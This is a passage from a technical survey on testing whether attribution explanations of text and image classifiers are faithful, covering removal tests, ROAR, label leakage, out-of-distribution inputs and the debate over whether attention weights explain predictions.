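| Weight × full gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A method that chose its signs at random would fail about half the time, so a failure rate of 0.40 is poor. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention weights never being negative. In a restaurant review with both "good service" and "horrible garbage", attention can only mark both phrases as support for the negative verdict. But that explains only part of the result, because multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient also leaves every number positive, and it still cut the failure rate on AG News from 0.28 to 0.07. It can only have done so by ranking a different word first, so raw attention was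 often choosing the wrong word as well as lacking a sign.

The near-perfect result in the last row should be discounted somewhat, because one of the three ways to remove a word was to set its attention weight to zero. For small weights, this lowers the score by roughly the weight times the gradient, which is exactly what the method in that row reports. Also, someone who takes an attention weight to mean only that a word mattered, not in which direction, isn't wrong if the word turns out to oppose the verdict.

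Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect these failures. For one image model, explanations with many violations scored about the same on both as explanations with few, probably because the scores average over many words and the polarity test concerns only one. The polarity test has a different weakness when one input can back up another. In the OR model, deleting A gives ΔC = 0, which counts as no violation, and deleting C gives the same result.

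Later work found that signed attributions can have the wrong signs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a model with the effects of changing those features. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. Their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

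### Removing words in order

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a test that uses the whole ranking. The experimenter removes regions of an image one after another, starting with the one the heat map ranked highest, and tracks the model's score. Plotting the score against the number of removals gives a removal curve, which drops steeply at the start if the ranking is good. To produce an insertion curve, the experimenter starts with an empty input and restores the top-ranked features first.

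Averaging the fall in score over all the steps gives a single number. DeYoung and colleagues do this for text, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Removing several words at once partly solves the problem of backups, because the score drops once the last backup is removed.

The average also depends on the model, even when the explanation is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that add up four inputs, all equal to 1:

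- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Each model's coefficients are its true attributions. For f₁, removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation looks more faithful only because the second model relies on fewer inputs.

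The differences are larger in trained models. On short Yelp reviews, the best average score any word ordering could reach was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin's team found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score so that the worst possible ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rescaling often changed which models looked most faithfully explained, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. Older comparisons of methods on a single model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

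### Better than random words?

Deleting almost any words will change a model's score somewhat, so a fall in score is evidence for an explanation only if random words would have caused a smaller one. DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings in ERASER for this reason. These are their results for FEVER, where the model checks claims against source texts, and e-SNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another:

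| Ranking | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention did no better than chance. On e-SNLI, its comprehensiveness was slightly better than chance, but its sufficiency was worse. Without the last row for comparison, a reader could easily mistake 0.105 for a modest success.

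Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Random rankings in Zhou and Shah's study had a comprehensiveness of 0.218 on sentences from film reviews, which is higher than LIME's 0.212 on FEVER. But Zhou and Shah used a different model and dataset, and they averaged over every step of removing words until none were left, which increases the score of any ranking.

The random explanation must also be the same size as the one under test, because longer rationales generally do better on both measures, whichever words they contain. For example, a rationale that contains the whole input has a sufficiency of exactly 0. The margin over chance still isn't comparable between models. A random order scores 0.625 on average in both of Edin's linear models, but the true attributions beat it by 0.125 in one and 0.275 in the other.

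Beating random words is a low standard, and a direct search for a good score can meet it. Zhou and Shah argue that if a score measures the quality of an explanation, we should use the explanation with the best score. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME, and its explanations also did well on most other tests. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tried a cruder search that drew many random rationales for each input and kept the one with the best score. Limited to about 1,000 runs of the model, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, though LIME won on comprehensiveness in seven. The search may have found the words that the model relies on, or it may have tried so many sentence fragments that it found a few that happen to score well on a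 model that never saw such fragments in training.

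## Altered inputs unlike anything in the training data

Keeping a fifth of the Finch line might leave "brilliant finch". For a classifier trained on whole reviews, this fragment is an **out-of-distribution** input, meaning one unlike those in the training data, and nothing in its training ensures a sensible response. If the score falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of evidence the model relied on, or it may be the oddness of the remaining text.

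Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a model can lose because altered inputs are unlike its training data. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to label the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

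### Remove and retrain

Hooker's team turned this experiment into a test of explanation methods called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new model from random starting parameters on each altered training set.
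4. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way, averaged over five training runs.
5. Repeat all this with rankings that ignore the model, namely a random one and the output of an edge detector.

A method scores better the further accuracy falls. The new model was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so it should no longer make errors just because such pixels are unfamiliar.

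The team tested 18 methods and variants on three image collections. Three popular gradient-based methods did worse than random rankings on every collection and at every level of removal. These methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy gradient maps, did far better than random rankings.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one whose outputs the method explained. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, either the original model didn't use those pixels or other pixels carried the same information.

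That second possibility can make a faithful explanation fail. Suppose the film classifier relies on "finch" and ignores "peter", and the explanation correctly highlights "finch". An experimenter deletes "finch" from every review and retrains. The new classifier learns to rely on "peter" instead, so accuracy stays the same and the explanation looks worthless. Hooker's team recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. But this doesn't help when the explanation was right to leave out "peter".

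Their check on artificial data has a similar problem. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed without retraining, but with retraining it held up until all 12 were gone, which they counted as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features also contained noise from a shared source. They used a least-squares model, which gives weight to the 12 signal-free features because those features help cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore depended on features that ROAR rated as irrelevant. ROAR correctly identified which features carried the signal, but deletion without retraining was more informative about what the original model used.

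A heat map can also get a good ROAR score for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. This is probably because a blurred map removes solid patches rather than scattered pixels. A model retrained on bird photographs with a random 90% of individual pixels removed had an accuracy of 61.95%, compared with 5.33% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Hooker's team had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed areas may explain part of those methods' advantage.

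### Explanations that give away the answer

Some explanation methods, such as two-model rationales, train a selector and a predictor together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let the selector keep only one pixel per image. The predictor labelled 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the full images.

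A single pixel can't show what a digit looks like, but its position can encode which digit it is. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit and pick a pixel at a position reserved for that class, such as one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor can then get the answer from the position alone, whatever the pixel contains. This is called label leakage, and it is a good reason to doubt that a select-then-predict design is faithful by construction. ROAR doesn't reliably detect it, because ROAR's new model trains on inputs that the explanation has altered and can learn the same code.

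Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluation model on inputs from which a coin toss has removed or kept each feature. The evaluator learns to predict with missing features, but because the gaps are random, it can't learn a code that links their pattern to the label. The experimenter then gives it only the features an explanation selected and measures its accuracy. With L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. With selections from the team's own method, REAL-X, it was right 86.7% of the time. REAL-X had an advantage because it trains its selector against a predictor that also learns from inputs with random gaps.

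EVAL-X can also detect a subtler omission. In some artificial datasets, the sign of one feature decided which of two other groups of features determined the label. L2X selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of examples, depending on the dataset, because the predictor could already infer the sign from which group L2X selected. REAL-X selected the feature for every example.

But as Hase and colleagues point out, the evaluator is again a different model from the one being explained. The 11.4% shows that the selected pixels are not enough to identify a digit. An explanation could select pixels that identify the digit very well, and score highly, even though the model under study had relied on other pixels.

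### Why strange inputs matter for a single model

Hase's team think that Hooker's team misdescribed the problem. If an experimenter masks a word and a particular trained model becomes less confident, there is no doubt about the cause: the word was replaced, and the replacement changed the output. The model might have responded differently if it had trained on masked text, but then it would have been a different model. They therefore offer another argument against out-of-distribution inputs:

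1. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a label.
2. The score depends on the model's output for an altered input.
3. If the training data contained nothing like the altered input, the model could not have learned from the data how to respond to it. Its output there depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that its design and settings gave it before training.
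4. The score therefore partly reflects the seed and the prior, which people don't expect it to reflect.
5. An explanation that conveys something other than what people expect is misleading ("socially misaligned", in a phrase they take from Jacovi and Goldberg), and so is a faithfulness score with the same fault.

Their example is a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure how important "brilliant" is, an experimenter replaces it with a mask, a special token that stands for a hidden word. Since the input is only one word long, every altered input is the same lone mask, which never appears in the dictionary. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, agree on every word and both give "brilliant" 0.95. If one happens to give the mask 0.50 and the other 0.90, the importance of "brilliant" is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the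 second. (The numbers are invented.)

The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that either measurement is wrong. The first copy's output does fall by 0.45 when a mask replaces "brilliant". It is a mistake to read this drop as the amount of evidence the model found in the word, because that assumes the model treats a mask as the absence of evidence, and nothing in its training made it do so. The first premise is a claim about what people want to know. The paper gives no survey evidence for it, and some people may want to know something else. For instance, a developer whose system will receive damaged text needs to know how this model responds to gaps, whatever the reason for its response. The third premise is a matter of degree, since random seeds also affect what models do with ordinary inputs.

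### Training a model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues' solution is **counterfactual training**, which means showing the model incomplete inputs while it learns the task. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with random words missing by up to 22.9 points.

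It also lowered the comprehensiveness of the random search's explanations on every dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the average fell from 0.558 to 0.316. On SNLI, which uses the same sentence-pair task as e-SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −0.015 to 0.154. The team conclude that some of the search's earlier success was due to the strangeness of the fragments, because it is easier to find a few words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never learned to handle fragments.

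Comprehensiveness may have fallen for another reason. A classifier that must label a review from a random tenth of it has to use whatever clues are left, so it may develop more backups, which reduce comprehensiveness. More backups should also make it easier to find a few words that are enough by themselves, which would improve sufficiency. On SNLI, sufficiency got worse, which supports the team's explanation. On the other datasets, the random search's sufficiency didn't change much, so either explanation could account for the fall in comprehensiveness.

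Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method and add checks that it worked. In half of each training batch, they mask anywhere from none to all of the words in a text, and they leave the other half complete. On 16 datasets, this caused no general loss of performance on complete texts, though the models needed roughly twice as much training. One check was to mask every word. This leaves only the text's length, so a model that handles masking properly should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. Models with ordinary training did worse than this baseline, while those trained on masked texts matched it.

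The team also compared the model's internal values on masked test texts with its values on randomly masked validation texts. They did this separately for each explanation method because masking based on an explanation might differ from random masking. The comparison can show that a text is unusual for the model but can't rule that out. For a few datasets, it flagged fully masked texts that the other check had passed.

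Madsen and colleagues then measured faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked words in steps, recalculating the ranking after each step, and comparing the fall in performance with the fall from masking random words. Methods that themselves work by masking words scored as the most faithful, partly because the test also masks words. Occlusion has the same advantage on single-word tests.

Unlike ROAR and EVAL-X, both approaches test the model that people will use, but the developer has to choose one of them before training the model. For a model already in use, an experimenter can fine-tune a copy on altered inputs, as *F-Fidelity* (2024) does, but the copy may rely on different words than the original does.

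Some language models learn to handle missing inputs as part of their normal training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that is trained to restore randomly masked tokens. Because masks can appear at any position during training, an experimenter can later remove inputs by masking them, without a separate round of training. The model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that a language model can be trained this way and still be usable, but Steerling-8B's design includes other constraints too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance.

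### Choosing what to put in the gap

For ordinary models, the effect of removing words depends a lot on what replaces them. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on BERT and RoBERTa, two text models that learn general language skills by filling in masked words before they train on a particular task. They removed random words and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced words with masks or blocked the model's attention to them. Cutting words out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing their vectors with zeros lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than masks did.

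The fifth option was to have a language model suggest plausible replacements and to average the predictions over them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends realistic replacements of this kind, but notes that someone then has to validate the model that generates them. In Hase's comparison, though, they were often more than 10 points worse than the best option. This may not mean that the altered inputs were unlike the training data. If a language model replaces "brilliant" with "dreadful", the review is still ordinary English, but it now contains evidence for the opposite verdict. Accuracy can fall for either reason. After counterfactual training, the differences between the other four options almost vanished.

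*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a large language model may refuse to answer if the altered text is unnatural, or may answer using knowledge from its training even after an experimenter has masked the relevant part of the input.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the choice of replacement affects the verdict on an explanation. They keep the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and remove the rest in one of two ways. The first is deletion. The second, retrieval infill, puts in tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out those that would indicate a label. They then calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

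(s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input))

Finally, they do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of equal size and report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty input 0.50, a difference of 0.28. The explanation names "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, which keeps 0.22 of that difference, or 79%, and the win rate is 92%. With infill, the score is 0.61, which keeps 39%, and the win rate is 68%.

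The study covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English tasks, and explanations from attention and gradients. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB (long film reviews) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (short film-review sentences) | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

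Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of 55% or more as positive evidence of faithfulness. Switching from deletion to infill moved the result across that threshold in 5 of 28 cases (18%). The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is exceptional. On short texts, deletion exceeded infill by a median of only 1.7 points. So the choice usually matters little, but an experimenter who tries only one option can't tell whether it matters a lot in their case.

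With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had a win rate below 50%, which the study calls worse than random. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which sometimes ranked an opening "a" first and ignored the adjectives. "Worse than random" is too strong for some of these combinations, since six were within three percentage points of 50% and only two were below 40%.

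Basu and Chakraborty use random sets of matching size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar correction for tests that use attribution scores to decide how much of each word to keep. But comparing against random sets doesn't remove the problem of strange inputs. When Basu and Chakraborty tested attention on GPT-2 with SST-2, its win rate was 59.8% when they deleted words and 12.9% when they replaced them with an "unknown word" token. The random sets went through the same replacement, so the comparison accounted for the average damage, but not for damage that depends on which words remain. Masks had been among the safest choices for BERT because its early training used them constantly, whereas GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, without masks.

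Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both deletion and infill, and they treat agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement is better evidence than either result alone, but the two tests are not fully independent. In their example, deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive" and infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", and the model is unlikely to have trained on many reviews that look like either.

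## Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction

If the explanation is a set of attention weights, an experimenter can test it by keeping the input fixed, overwriting the weights, running the rest of the computation, and checking whether the output changes.

Jain and Wallace did this in *Attention is not Explanation*. One of their examples is a negative film review to which a classifier gave a probability of 0.01 of being positive. The classifier's attention weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and also gave 0.01. Their argument runs as follows:

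1. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should give a different prediction.
2. For many inputs, very different weights give practically the same prediction.
3. So for those inputs, the attention weights don't explain the prediction.

They also argue from exclusivity. "Waste" and "was" can't each be the word responsible for the output, they say, so if both sets of weights produce that output, a heat map of either set is misleading.

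In their models, an encoder turns the text into one vector per position, a single attention step averages the vectors, and a final layer computes the output. The main encoder is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions, so the vector at any position can carry information about the whole text. For comparison, they used an "averaging" encoder, which computes each vector from the word at that position alone.

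### Attention and other measures of importance

Before changing any weights, Jain and Wallace checked whether attention agreed with gradients and with leave-one-out scores (occlusion, ignoring the direction of the change). They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. These are some of the averages, with a range where the classes differed:

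| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

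With the averaging encoder, a word can affect the average only through its own position, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by how strongly the output responds to its vector. This guarantees some agreement between gradients and attention. With the recurrent encoder, "waste" also changes the vectors at other positions, so the weight at its own position no longer limits its influence.

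Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores aren't the ground truth about a model, and that nobody knows how strongly attention should correlate with them. They also concede that long reviews contain many irrelevant words, whose more or less random order lowers τ, and that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally at least 0.2 higher than either's agreement with attention.

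In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the argument convincing but disputed the rest. Later work gives a reason to doubt it. According to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, two variants of SHAP and two other methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, so Neely's team concluded that agreement shouldn't be a criterion for evaluating explanations. If established methods often disagree, low agreement with one of them isn't strong evidence against attention.

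### Shuffling the weights and searching for new ones

In the first of two tests that change the weights, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times for each input, keeping the vectors the same. They recorded the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance (TVD). With two labels, TVD is the change in the probability of either label. For the review with "waste", the median was 0.006. Every dataset had inputs where one position had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference.

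The second test was a search for what they call adversarial attention, the set of weights most different from the original that changes the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ KL(α ∥ m) + ½ KL(α̃ ∥ m)

Here m is the average of the two sets, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two sets have no position in common. For many inputs, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to this maximum.

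The main exception was the diabetes task, in which the model predicts from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and the search couldn't find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words, when present, almost determine the answer. The exception shows that attention can pass these tests.

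Shuffling the attention weights can also change the output very little simply because the model is very confident. Classifiers like these compute a number z and convert it into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Reducing z from 10 to 7 changes the probability by less than 0.001, so shuffling could have a large effect on z that hardly shows in the output.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

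The model computes its attention weights, so an experimenter can't freely replace them. The attention component was trained together with the encoder and the final layer, and each works properly only with the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention was a candidate explanation because the model was trained to put weight on those words, and that overwriting the component's output removes this reason. Ju and colleagues, quoted in Bibal's survey, go further and say that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model". Jain and Wallace had admitted that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

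The objection is strong against the search, which can pick out odd weights because they happen to preserve the output. It is weaker against shuffling, which often barely changed the output even though unfamiliar weights should, if anything, change it more than familiar ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides "an explanation, not the explanation". In the OR model, for instance, a heat map that highlights only A is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace anticipated this point. They think a model should highlight all plausible explanations in such cases, but accept that others may be satisfied with one that is sufficient.

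The reply works when a prediction has two real causes. It doesn't help much with "waste" and "was", since few people would accept "was" as even a partial reason. But a recurrent encoder may have put information about "waste" into the vector at "was", in which case both sets of weights could emphasize the same evidence.

**A separate search for each input has too much freedom.** In a two-label classifier, the final layer effectively gives each position i a score sᵢ, and the output is σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …), where αᵢ is the attention weight on position i. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and so 179 weights. Because the weights must sum to one and the output must stay fixed, 177 of them can vary independently. It would be surprising if a search with that much freedom failed to find alternative weights.

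Suppose a text has three positions with scores 6, 0 and 3, and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The weighted average is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. Putting all the weight on the third position gives the same average and probability, although the JSD between the two sets of weights is at its maximum. But putting all the weight on the second position gives an average of 0, and the probability falls to 0.5. The output therefore depends heavily on the weights, even though a completely different set can produce the same output.

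So the first step of Jain and Wallace's argument is too demanding if it means that every very different set of weights must change the output. An explanation by attention requires only that many of them would. Shuffling tests that weaker claim better, because it samples from the alternatives instead of searching for the most favourable one. If the scores were 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0, no change to the weights would make much difference to the output, so the weights would explain very little. Bibal and colleagues report that Tutek and Šnajder found something like this in recurrent models, where all the input words had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

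Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary between training runs of the same model. If two runs already produce quite different weights, finding a third set by search is less remarkable.

### Eight random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary between training runs by training the recurrent model eight times with different random seeds and comparing the weights with the original model's. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases varied a lot from seed to seed, so the very different weights that the search had found there look less impressive.

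This variation can also count against attention. If eight models give the same answers but highlight different words in a discharge summary, a doctor who reads one heat map learns something about that training run, but perhaps not much about how the answer depends on the summary. The seed experiment shows roughly how much heat maps ordinarily differ, but that difference may still be large enough to make them a poor guide.

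### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main reply was to train a complete second model to make the same predictions as the base model with different attention weights. The new model computes its own weights, and it has to use one set of parameters for every input, so it can't pick convenient weights for each review separately. For each input, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

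loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ∥ α_b)

The subscripts a and b denote the adversary and the base model, ŷ is a prediction, and α is a set of attention weights. The first term penalizes differences between the two models' predictions, while the second rewards differences between their attention weights and is scaled by λ.

For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the best F1 among those whose average JSD from the base model was above 0.4. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of positive cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

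| Dataset | Base model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | TVD from base predictions | JSD from base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

A JSD of 0.405 is what one would get by taking 58% of the weight away from some words, leaving them with none, and giving it to words that had none before. The IMDb adversary made this large a change with no loss of accuracy. (Its slightly higher F1 means nothing, since Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the best adversary by its score on the test data.)

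Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results are more favourable to Jain and Wallace than this selection. With a slightly larger λ, the IMDb adversary reached a JSD of 0.615, equivalent to moving 89% of the weight, and still had an F1 of 0.905. On SST, an adversary with a JSD of 0.624 lowered F1 by only 0.01. The diabetes adversary did worse. Its F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

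They still call the effect in the original search a considerable exaggeration, because the search could change the weights more than a trained adversary could for the same change in predictions. They illustrate this with the Finch line, which the base model and both kinds of adversary scored above 0.998. Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

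But part of the gap between the methods comes from retraining the model rather than from attention. The search could stay within 0.01 of the original prediction because it kept the trained encoder and final layer. A newly trained model can't match predictions that closely. Even with λ at zero, when nothing pushed the attention weights apart, its predictions differed from the base model's by an average of 0.011 on IMDb and 0.032 on SST.

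The runs with λ at zero also provide some evidence for attention. The loss in these runs rewarded only similar predictions, but the new model's attention weights still ended up close to the base model's, with a JSD of 0.043 on IMDb and no more than 0.098 on any dataset. The weights therefore don't seem to be arbitrary in ordinary training, even if adversarial training can change them.

### What the dispute settled

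Training an adversary avoids the objection to swapping weights, but it tests something different. Jain and Wallace asked whether the base model would have given the same output with other weights, whereas the trained adversary shows that another model can give nearly the same outputs with other weights. Both models' heat maps could be faithful, each to its own model, as with the two sorting programs.

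The alternative weights are therefore evidence against attention as an explanation if the heat map is supposed to show how the output depends on the words, but not if it only records a step inside one model. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion, linking Jain and Wallace's tests to the prediction assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply more to the model assumption.

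Jain and Wallace's practical warning still holds for these recurrent classifiers. A reader shouldn't assume that a highlighted word is responsible for the output, because the encoder has mixed information from different words and very different attention weights often give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that these adversarial weights are a reason for caution for anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

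The claim in Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", does not hold in general. Attention behaved as an explanation should on positive diabetes cases, and its weights were stable across random seeds on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that fixed, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets are poor tests of attention. The trained adversary's weights mostly worked poorly when they were used to guide a simpler network.

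Mohankumar and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, tried to fix the problem by training recurrent networks to keep the vectors at different positions more distinct. People found the resulting attention weights more plausible, and the weights did better on tests of faithfulness. This fits the idea that the problem was largely in the encoder. Other researchers showed that a developer can train a model so that its attention map doesn't reveal its use of particular words, which is more serious for anyone using these maps to audit a model.

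### Other tasks

Both 2019 papers drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only two-label classification. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy on IMDb fell by 5.1 points, from 90.7%. On SNLI, where the model compares two sentences, it fell by 41.0 points, from 75.7%, and on questions about CNN articles by 54.8 points, from 63.4%. For English-to-German translation, shuffling reduced the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 1.6.

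Their explanation is that a classifier that takes one text as input computes each position's weight from that position's vector and fixed parameters. Attention then works like a gate that scales each vector up or down, and the recurrent encoder could do much of that itself. When the input is two texts, the weights on one depend on the other, so they carry information about which parts of the first text matter to the second.

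These losses show that the model needs its attention weights for such tasks, but not that the words with the largest weights are responsible for the answer. Vashishth's team also didn't search for the weights that differ most from the originals while preserving the output, so their results address the shuffling test but not the exclusivity argument.

### Transformers

Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel and compute their own weights. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled these weights, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classifying a single text.

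But transformers also have a mathematical version of the problem of alternative weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that when a text has more than a certain number of tokens, infinitely many sets of weights for a head give exactly the same output. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. For each position, a head outputs α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + … + αₙtₙ, where n is the number of tokens and the t's are vectors computed from the text.
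2. These vectors all lie in a space of at most d dimensions, where d is the size of the head (64 in BERT).
3. If n is larger than d + 1, there are changes to the weights that cancel out in the sum and also add up to zero, so that the new weights still sum to one.
4. The original weights are all above zero, so a small enough change of this kind leaves them all positive.

In the example with scores of 6, 0 and 3, adding 0.1 to each of the first two weights and taking 0.2 from the third changes the sum by 0.6 + 0 − 0.6 = 0. For a text of 128 tokens, every head in BERT has at least 63 independent changes like this. They leave the output exactly the same, whereas Jain and Wallace allowed it to change by up to 0.01. However, the theorem guarantees only that some change is possible. If the relevant weights are close to zero, the change may be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show that a heat map could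 look completely different.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to swapping weights also applies here. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head's own computation could have produced them, a stricter condition than requiring them to be positive and sum to one.

Brunner's team propose removing the part of the attention weights that cancels out and examining the rest, which they call effective attention. BERT's middle layers put a lot of weight on a token that marks the end of a sentence. Most of this weight is absent from the effective attention, so it had no effect on the head's output. Someone reading only the raw weights would have thought the token was important.

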